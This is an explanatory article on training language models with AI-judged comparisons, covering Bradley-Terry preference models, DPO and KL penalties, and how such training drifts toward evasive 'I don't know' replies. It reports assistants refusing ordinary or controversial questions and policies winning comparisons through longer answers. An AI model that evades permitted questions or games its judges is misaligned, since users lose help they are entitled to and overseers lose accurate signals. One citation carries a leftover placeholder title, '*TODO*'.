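# Training language models toward their own preferred outputs with Bradley-Terry preference models, and the collapse into "I don't know"

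## What does it mean to train a language model toward the outputs it prefers?

Training a language model toward its own preferred outputs is a way of adjusting a model after its initial training. Developers have the model write two answers to the same request, then ask a judge, which is the same model or a close relative, a question such as "which response is less harmful?" They use many of these verdicts to make the winning kinds of answer more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. It is cheap and works well enough that developers of chat assistants use it widely. However, it can push a model toward giving answers with no substance far too often, because a judge finds nothing in them to object to.

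### Sampling, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. "Sampling two answers" means doing this twice with the same prompt, which usually gives two different answers because the random draws differ. A model is therefore a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a rule a policy, which is now the usual name for the model being trained.

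Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, only teaches a model to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, gave the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences that gave the name and the dates of George W. Bush's two terms.

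Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example answers that developers supply, adjusting its parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, and each whole answer gets a score. The update then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning works on the response as a whole and carries information about which responses to avoid as well as which to give. However, it makes whatever raises the score more likely, whether or not the people who set up the scoring had that kind of answer in mind.

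### The loop

With those pieces the training procedure has four steps.

1. Sample answers. The policy, or a model close to it, generates two answers to each of many thousands of prompts.
2. Ask a judge which is better. A language model receives the prompt, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and a sentence that fixes what "better" means. In the simplest format the text ends with "The answer is:", and the judge's probabilities for the two labels are the verdict. A verdict of 0.7 for A, recorded as a probability instead of a bare win, is a soft label.
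3. Turn verdicts into scores. A verdict is about a pair, and reinforcement learning needs a number for a single answer. So developers train another network, the preference model, to give winners higher numbers than losers. The usual link between numbers and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.
4. Train the policy to score higher. The policy generates fresh answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward whatever scored well.

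*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) divides the same procedure into five steps because it lists writing the prompts separately. Another variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model.

The judge is not used in step 4. Its verdicts are by then a fixed dataset, and the policy is trained to maximize a learned approximation of them. This works while the policy's answers still resemble the ones the judge compared. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper from the AI developer Anthropic that set the pattern for RLAIF, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues generated their answer pairs with the same model that they then used as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They suspected that this would help because the policy's answers would be similar to those in the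 pairs, "at least during early phases of RL". Later in training, the policy may produce answers unlike any in the comparisons, and the preference model will still score them.

### What "prefers" means

In this setting, "the model prefers A" means that, given this judge prompt, the judge put more probability on the label (A) than on the label (B). It does not assume that the model wants anything. Kundu and colleagues trained their models against stating desires for power or survival, but they write that they do not posit that conversational AI systems necessarily have desires, goals or preferences. They study the text such systems tend to produce. The same caution applies to a judge's verdicts. For example, they asked their judge which response was most consistent with the philosopher Derek Parfit's views on identity, and a model can answer that without favoring those views.

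So a preference in this sense is always relative to a question, and the same judge, with the same parameters, can prefer a different answer when the question changes. The best early evidence of how much preferences can differ between two questions comes from human judgments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. Some paid workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which was then counted as the loser in training. A preference model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other, so "better" would have had no stable meaning in that data without further specification.

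Preference is also different from likelihood. Suppose a policy complies with requests to break into a neighbour's wifi nine times in ten and refuses once in ten. About 18% of its answer pairs will then contain one of each. A judge asked which response is less harmful should favour the refusal in nearly all of those pairs, so training will move the policy toward something it rarely did before. If the judge always favoured the policy's most common output, training would only make that output more common.

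Self-preference bias is different from training a model toward the outputs it prefers. Lambert uses the term for a finding in several studies that language models, acting as judges, favour their own responses over those of other models. A judge with this bias prefers familiar text more than its quality warrants. A model can be trained on its own preferences without having the bias, and a biased judge may be grading systems it will never help to train. When both answers come from the same model, the bias gives the judge no obvious reason to pick either one, though it could still favour whichever answer looks more typical.

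### How much "self" there is

Descriptions of these methods use "self" loosely. At one extreme, the same weights produce the outputs and supply the training signal. Lambert describes a related method, on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt contains a hint or a correct solution, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This method doesn't compare pairs of outputs, but it shows how a model can provide a useful training signal for itself when the two prompts contain different information.

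A looser arrangement uses a frozen earlier copy of the policy as the judge. An even looser one uses a sibling, a model from the same family that differs in size or later training. *Constitutional AI* describes its judge as "an independent model", typically one that has only been pretrained. The paper is often taken as a case of a model grading itself, and Bai and colleagues encourage that reading by calling the method self-improvement and attributing the harmlessness labels to the language model itself. The 2023 follow-up by Kundu and colleagues spread the roles more widely, across three sets of weights, so no model graded its own answers. The judge was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, the answer pairs came from a partly trained assistant with 6.4 billion, and the policy started as a partly trained assistant with 175 billion.

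How closely the judge is related to the model being trained probably matters most for errors. If a model has learned a falsehood, a judge with the same weights will tend to rate that falsehood highly when the model produces it. Sibling models that learned from much the same pretraining text should share many of these errors, but not all. Unlike a frozen copy, a judge that is updated along with the policy can also shift its standard during training.

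### From human comparisons to AI comparisons

People were the first judges in this training loop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of what they did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

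Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people can often recognise behaviour that they can't demonstrate or write down as a formula, and because in some domains people found it easier to compare two clips than to score one. The contractors could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. If they couldn't compare them, the researchers left that pair out of the data. A judge choosing between (A) and (B) has neither option. A soft label near 0.5 is a fair substitute for calling the clips equally good, but the two-label format has no way to record that the judge can't compare them.

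Researchers then collected human comparisons of chatbot answers. Anthropic used separate sets for helpfulness and harm to train its assistant. Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* replaced the human judgments of harmlessness with a model's, kept the human judgments for helpfulness, and introduced the term RLAIF. Lambert now describes RLAIF as a default method in the research literature.

Cost explains much of that. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent. *Constitutional AI* used 182,831 model-made harmlessness comparisons, which at those prices would cost more than $180,000 from people and under $2,000 from a model. Using a model also saves time, because developers who change the objective can relabel the data without hiring anyone.

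Bai and colleagues had two further reasons. First, they expected AI systems to do more and more tasks at or above human level, and wanted methods of supervision that could keep up. Second, they wanted a training objective that people could read. Nobody can read an objective made up of tens of thousands of human labels, whereas the AI judge in *Constitutional AI* worked from 16 written principles. They also conceded that handing more of the judging to machines may obscure how decisions are made.

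The savings come with a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while model-made data has little noise but a lot of bias. Bias is worse for a training loop in one respect, because random mistakes partly cancel over a hundred thousand comparisons. A consistent lean toward some kind of answer does not cancel, and the preference model will learn it as if it were part of the goal.

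### The assistant that only says "I don't know"

One such lean is toward not answering. Bai and colleagues remark that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. This assistant was hypothetical, but they were responding to a problem with their previous one, which was trained on human comparisons. It often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. In their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues had already observed that replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on prompts designed to provoke harm.

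The problem of rewarding uninformative replies is older than RLAIF. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes GenericBot, a dummy system that replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters judged whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific. When a question ended "Do I look nerdy?", they marked "I don't know" as sensible but not specific. If they had judged only whether replies were sensible, that reply would have received full marks.

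"I don't know" is often the right output for a model, so it helps to distinguish abstention from refusal and evasion. A model abstains when it declines because it doesn't know the answer. It refuses when it declines because answering would be wrong or dangerous, whether or not it could have answered. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, the revised response to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi refuses on the grounds that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A model evades when it avoids the question without giving a reason that fits it, typically by saying "I can't answer that". Kundu and colleagues show a stranger example from late in one training run, when the assistant replied to a playful question about being invisible in a high school by saying that it was not designed to answer questions about being invisible.

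How to classify the reply "I don't know" depends on the context. It is a correct abstention when the user asks what they had for breakfast, a mistaken one when they ask for the capital of France and the model would have answered correctly, and an evasion when the model says it instead of objecting to the wifi request.

The model has partial knowledge of many questions that fall between the breakfast and the capital, and whether it should answer them depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a correct answer is worth *b*, a wrong one is worth −*c*, abstaining is worth zero, and the model would be right with probability *p*. Answering is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). This threshold is one half if a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, and 90% if it is nine times as bad.

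A judge asked only which response is less harmful has no reason to credit a correct answer for being useful, so in the same formula *b* is zero and the threshold rises to 1. Answering can then never score better than "I don't know", however much the model knows.

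## How does the Bradley-Terry model turn comparisons into a training signal?

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that links verdicts to scores in 1952. If answer A has score *r*(A) and answer B has score *r*(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores, written σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Inverting the formula gives the gap as the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

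Suppose a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model adds the score gaps, which multiplies the odds, and so predicts how often the judge would prefer A to C without a direct comparison.

| Pair | Win rate | Odds | Score gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 2.70 to 1 | 0.99 | 173 |
| B over C | 62% | 1.63 to 1 | 0.49 | 85 |
| A over C (predicted) | 82% | 4.41 to 1 | 1.48 | 258 |

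The last column uses the Elo scale from chess, which many language model leaderboards also use. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives the Elo formula, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of Bradley-Terry score is therefore worth 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

The 82% is a stronger claim than just that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that the Bradley-Terry model also determines how often the judge will prefer A to C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time.

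One justification for the logistic curve comes from a model of human judges. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that each answer has a true value, that each annotator perceives it with some personal error, and that the difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution. The Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly from these assumptions. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's older model, which has a similar curve. A single AI judge isn't a group of annotators with independent errors, so for RLAIF the curve is mostly a convenient assumption.

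### Fitting the scores

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For a single comparison with a winner *w* and a loser *l*, this amounts to minimizing the loss

−log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. For a table with one score per item, an old, simple procedure finds the minimum loss. According to *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed that the likelihood has a single maximum and suggested reaching it by repeatedly dividing each item's wins by a weighted count of its comparisons.

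A soft label needs only a small change. If the judge put probability *p* on A, and *d* is the gap *r*(A) − *r*(B), the loss becomes

−*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*)

The slope of this loss with respect to *d* is σ(*d*) − *p*, the predicted chance minus the label. Training widens the gap when the prediction is too low, narrows it when it is too high, and stops when the prediction matches the label. With a label of 0.73, training therefore stops widening the gap at 0.99.

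A hard label sets *p* to 1, so the slope never reaches zero and a bigger lead for the winner always lowers the loss. In a table of scores, an answer that has won every comparison therefore has no finite best score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles this by adding a penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a unique minimum. Very confident soft labels cause a milder problem of the same kind. With a label of 0.999, for example, the loss is lowest at a gap of 6.9. This is one reason to clamp a judge's probabilities to a narrower range. Soft labels are still useful, since Xu and colleagues report that they gave more accurate score estimates than counting wins.

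Usually no set of scores fits the verdicts exactly. Suppose the judge in the example also compares A with C, and prefers A only 75% of the time. No scores can produce 73%, 62% and 75% together. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts 70.4%, 59.4% and 77.6%, each off by 2.6 points. It still matches every answer's average win rate. For A, the observed and predicted averages are both 74%.

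The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this more generally: adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted verdicts nor the best policy. So if the judge only compared answers to the same prompt, an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero.

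### From a table of scores to a network

A table of scores works well for a leaderboard, where each model is compared many times. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In training data for a preference model, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so *N* answers come with only *N*/2 comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that score estimates can become unstable when the network of comparisons is sparse or poorly connected. Here the network consists of isolated pairs, so a table could record that A beat B but not how either compares with answers in other pairs. The policy will also write new answers during training, and the table would have no scores for them.

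So developers replace the table with a neural network. They usually take a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and add a layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number, *r*. The loss is the same as before, but each comparison now adjusts parameters that all answers share, so comparing two poems also changes the scores of other poems, and perhaps of letters and recipes.

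The network can estimate the score of an answer that no judge has compared only from features the answer shares with compared ones. If answers that open with an apology often won, an apologetic opening will tend to raise the scores of answers to entirely different questions. Sun and colleagues prove that the network's score gaps converge to the true ones if the true score varies smoothly with the features and there are enough comparisons. Their bound describes average error over pairs like those in the data, so it guarantees little about kinds of answers the judge never saw.

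The bound also gets worse for lopsided pairs. A one-point error in the win rate changes the estimated score gap by only 0.04 between 50% and 51%, but by 0.70 between 98% and 99%. When one answer nearly always wins, the data therefore show which answer is better but give only a rough estimate of the gap. Sun and colleagues conclude that compared answers should be fairly close in quality.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

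If developers trained a policy only to maximize the score, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate and preserves variety in the answers.

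Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy gives to answer *y*, and ref(*y*) for the reference model's probability. For one prompt, the policy should maximize the average, over the answers it writes, of

*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*) / ref(*y*))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

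This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the expression by β doesn't move the optimum, and *r*(*y*)/β is the logarithm of exp(*r*(*y*)/β), so the expression becomes

−log(π(*y*) / (ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)))

Let *Z* be the sum of ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing each term by *Z* gives a proper set of probabilities, *q*(*y*). The quantity to maximize is now log *Z* minus the KL divergence of the policy from *q*. The policy can't change *Z*, and the divergence is smallest when π equals *q*. The best policy is therefore

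π(*y*) = ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Nobody can compute *Z* for a language model because it sums over every possible text, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate this policy by trial and error. But *Z* cancels in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, so the policy's odds of writing A instead of B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β).

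That multiplier can be very large when β is small. If the judge prefers A to B 73% of the time, and the reference model writes A 1% of the time and B the other 99%, then with β = 1 the best policy writes A 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same gap of 0.99 multiplies the odds by about 21,000, and the best policy writes A 99.5% of the time, so a fairly mild preference becomes a near-certainty. The same multiplication determines how much of the policy's output a reply such as "I don't know" can make up.

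### Direct preference optimization

DPO uses the exact solution to skip the preference model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the score in terms of the policy:

*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*) / ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only a difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the unknown β log *Z* cancels. The loss for one comparison becomes

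−log σ(β log(π(*w*) / ref(*w*)) − β log(π(*l*) / ref(*l*)))

The DPO loss is easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The policy's own probabilities replace the score. Each step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders badly. The policy and reference agree at the start, so every pair has weight 0.5. Once the implied score gap in favour of the winner reaches 2, the weight falls to 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. With the weighting, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding single-turn conversations.

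The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and training reaches that optimum. The equivalence isn't guaranteed if training stops earlier. Zhang and Ranganath prove that lowering the DPO loss need not raise the policy's win rate, whereas improving the reinforcement learning objective does raise a form of it. The DPO loss depends only on the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so it can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. They also found that objectives that target win rate directly perform worse in practice than the theory suggests, because they are hard to optimize.

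Hard labels are also a problem for DPO. Sun and colleagues cite an objection by Azar and colleagues that DPO can overfit when the recorded preferences are deterministic. Because the slope of the loss never reaches zero, the policy can always lower the loss by making the losing answer rarer, whatever the value of β. The penalty that should keep the policy near the reference model then stops doing so.

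### Cycles and ties

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the preferences form a cycle. No scores can reproduce it, because *r*(A) would have to be greater than itself. If the judge makes each of these choices 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

AI judges sometimes produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues took instructions from AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and had a judge compare three models' answers in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4 to 8% of the instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23%. Both judges are old now. Position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second, caused some of the cycles. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were about equally good, as is usual when one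 policy writes all the answers.

Averaging over many instructions removes most of this problem. When Xu and colleagues pooled GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared. Ranking the models with a Bradley-Terry fit over all pairs, instead of by win rate against one fixed opponent, raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. But a preference model scores individual answers, so averaging helps it less than it helps a leaderboard.

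The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so when two answers have equal scores, it gives each a 50% chance of winning, though a sensible judge might call them equally good. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Two answers correctly identify ballet as Ninette de Valois's field, and GPT-4 rated both 8.5, but the dataset still lists one as the winner. Training on that pair with DPO makes a good answer less likely.

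They add a tie as an outcome of its own. In their version, A must lead B by a margin α to count as the winner with the usual probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B) − α)

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after the two win probabilities. With Guo and colleagues' setting of α = 0.5, two answers with equal scores each win 38% of the time and tie 24% of the time. They report better preference accuracy than with DPO on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes another variant, Davidson's, which has a separate parameter for ties. Soft labels already largely handle ties, because a label of 0.5 pulls two scores together and has no effect once they are equal.

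### What a pooled fit ranks

When verdicts follow different standards, a Bradley-Terry fit can reverse the majority preference between two answers. Suppose a developer labels comparisons of three answers under two principles and doesn't record which principle produced which verdict. The first principle, used for 60% of the labels, ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the second ranks them B, C, A. In the pooled data, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The fit nevertheless puts B first and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time. If the developer deletes every comparison that involves C, A comes first.

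This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank answers by their average observed win rate. B scores higher than A because it averages 70%, from 40% against A and 100% against C, while A averages 60%. In voting theory, this average corresponds to the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry preference learning ranks answers by Borda count whenever the verdicts depend on something missing from the preference model's input, such as who the annotator is or what question the judge was asked. Their proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives a proof for leaderboards and cautions that the result may fail if some pairs are compared more often than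 others.

A win rate doesn't measure how much anyone gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Including it is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so training would remove it. *AnyRank* (2026) has a related example with tasks that allow partial credit. A policy that succeeds completely 70% of the time and fails completely otherwise outranks one that averages 85%, because it wins most of the direct comparisons. More data only reduces the statistical uncertainty in that ranking.

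When an AI judge works from 16 principles, as in *Constitutional AI*, and the preference model sees the answers without the principles, the judge's comparisons form this kind of pool. An answer that beats most of its rivals under every principle can rank first in the pool without being the best under any of them. Bland answers are well suited to this. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the preference model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range means that the standards conflict, and developers can then penalise the answer. In their tests on combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, this made the preference model much less likely to favour answers in which a chatbot had complied with a manipulative prompt.

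### How the choice of candidates changes the result

In a self-preference loop, the policy writes the answers that the judge compares, so common kinds of answer appear in comparisons far more often than rare ones. This breaks the assumption behind the Borda result. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in a setting where the right answer can be calculated.

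Their model read a description of a robot arm about to push a cube past an object it should not touch, and assigned a probability to each of 12 outcomes. The researchers simulated 80 variations of each push to get true probabilities for comparison. At first, the model's estimated probability of an accident was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons. A truthful judge saw two candidate outcomes and picked the one closer to what had actually happened, and the training applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the model's own probabilities. This is DPO with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns equal probability to all outcomes.

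The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 variations, even though the judge made no mistakes. An outcome wins a comparison by resembling what happened more than its rival does, so a near miss can win often without ever happening, and the loss turns those wins into probability. More comparisons didn't help. The researchers had calculated the loss's minimum before training, and the model ended up close to it. When they trained on the same comparisons with a loss that took the judge's rule into account, almost none of the probability moved to outcomes that never occurred.

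The location of that minimum depends on which candidates the judge compares. In the main runs, the researchers drew candidates from a mix that was 80% the model's own initial predictions and 20% uniform. The minimum then ranked outcomes differently from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. Shi and colleagues attribute the misplaced probability to the objective rather than the sampling, because 35 to 41 points were still misplaced when they repeated the training with four other mixes, including a fully uniform one. The mix did affect decisions based on the model's accident estimates. These lost 6 to 7 points of value when almost all the candidates came from the model's predictions, compared with about 2 points when at least half the mix was uniform.

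Shi and colleagues tested one small model on one simulated task, and didn't test a real reference model or other values of β. A chat assistant also has no true frequencies to match, so shifting probability between answers isn't a fault in itself. The finding about candidates should still hold in other settings because it follows from the loss, which scores each answer relative to the answers it was compared with. A different set of candidates can therefore change the ranking.

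### Keeping the model or replacing it

Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model can recover true score gaps from sparse data, but they argue that this is more than developers need. To pick the best of several answers, a preference model only has to rank them correctly. An ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison can do that too.

More than 12,000 runs compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers, using six base models and labels that were wrong between 5% and 38% of the time. Classifiers did better overall and with noisier labels. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, so the low noise in AI labels should favour them. However, the simulated annotators made exactly the logistic errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so the experiments couldn't show what happens with preference cycles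 or mixed principles.

The argument that order is enough also has a limit. Sun and colleagues tested their preference models by selecting the best of 500 answers, which depends only on the order of the scores. Under a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too, because the best policy depends on exp(*r*/β). Doubling every score doesn't change the order, but it has the same effect as halving β.

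Others would replace the single score. A network that reads both answers together and predicts the winner can represent cycles, but comparing *K* answers with each other takes on the order of *K*² runs, and the result can depend on which answer comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the network gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, each answer gets a pair (*a*, *b*), and the score of answer 1 against answer 2 is *a*₁*b*₂ − *b*₁*a*₂. If *b* is 1 for every answer, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap. If the pairs for three answers are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, the answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time.

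When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer to train toward, so these methods also change the goal. Zhang and colleagues train the policy to do well on average against answers from an opponent, usually an earlier version of itself. Others look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

The evidence for replacing Bradley-Terry with Zhang and colleagues' model is mixed. On cycles they constructed by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, their model predicted every verdict correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got 50 to 63% right. On RewardBench, a general test of preference models, the switch raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Policies trained with the new model won more often against GPT-4-Turbo, but their answers were longer,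 in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. After a correction for length, they did worse than the Bradley-Terry versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

A more flexible preference model also does not correct the judge. If the judge picks an empty answer over every alternative, that answer is not part of any cycle, and both the flexible model and the Bradley-Terry model will rank it first.

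## How are the comparisons obtained from the model itself?

In a self-preference loop, developers decide what text the judge is given, which of its probabilities count as its preference, and whether the judge stays fixed while the policy changes. Most later designs change only one or two of the choices made in the 2022 Constitutional AI pipeline.

### The Constitutional AI pipeline

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful. It often complied with harmful requests, so they first had it improve its own answers. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had generated the rest. For each prompt, the assistant wrote an answer, criticized it based on a principle, and revised it, then repeated the criticism and revision until there were four revisions. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained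 model on these revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 other prompts.

Fine-tuning on revisions makes the later comparisons more useful. If a policy complied with nearly every harmful request, most pairs would contain two harmful answers, and the judge could only pick the less bad one. After fine-tuning, harmless answers are common enough to appear in the pairs and be chosen.

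The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of the 182,831 prompts. The judge had no training as an assistant, so its input began with a few worked examples to make a label the likely continuation. The conversation, one of the 16 principles drawn at random, and the two answers followed. Software rescaled the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) to add up to 1. If the judge put 0.42 on (A), 0.18 on (B) and the rest on other tokens, the soft label for A would be 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.70.

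Bai and colleagues trained one preference model on these verdicts and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The AI judge supplied 57% of the comparisons. They then ran reinforcement learning on nearly 1.3 million prompts. A model had generated about three quarters of these prompts for this stage, so most of the prompts on which the preference model scored answers were not in its training data.

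To test the result, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message and the worker chose between them. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. The policies trained on AI feedback were significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback alone, with little loss of helpfulness. They were also more harmless than the model trained only on revisions, so the AI feedback improved harmlessness beyond the first stage.

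Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the human comparisons used to train the rival policy came from an earlier period when workers had no such instruction. Some of the gap therefore reflects the change in instructions. In a second test, which doesn't depend on that instruction, a model trained on human ratings estimated how harmful each answer was on a scale from 0 to 4, using 64 prompts and 256 answers to each. By this measure, the policies trained on AI feedback became less harmful during training, but so did the policy trained on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harm.

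### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues tried soft labels, hard labels, and clamped labels, which keep the judge's probability within a fixed range, such as 40 to 60%.

Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time on questions with known answers. Rounding a verdict of 0.55 up to 1 trains the preference model as if a near-tie were a certain win.

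They also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict. They used the helpful assistant as the judge because it reasoned better in writing than a pretrained model. On 438 test comparisons, written reasoning made larger models considerably more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, so the label that followed had a probability close to 0 or 1. That probability shows only that the label follows from the reasoning, not how easily the judge could have reasoned its way to the other answer.

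One remedy is to sample several pieces of reasoning and average the results. If four out of five favour A, the average is about 0.8. Bai and colleagues did this on the test comparisons and gained a little accuracy, but doing it for training data would have multiplied the computation needed for every label. They clamped the training probabilities instead. Limiting them to 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

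The range matters so much because each label sets a target gap between the winner's and loser's scores. Under a KL penalty, that gap determines how much the best policy multiplies the odds of writing the winner instead of the loser.

| Label for the winner | Score gap | Elo gap | Multiplier on the policy's odds when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 70 | 58 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 241 | about 1 million |
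| 0.99 | 4.60 | 798 | about 10²⁰ |

Real training doesn't reach the figures in the last column, because the preference model won't reproduce every label exactly and the policy stops short of the optimum. But a confident mistake still does more damage than an unsure one, because at the start, when two scores are equal, a label of 0.99 pushes them apart about five times as hard as a label of 0.60.

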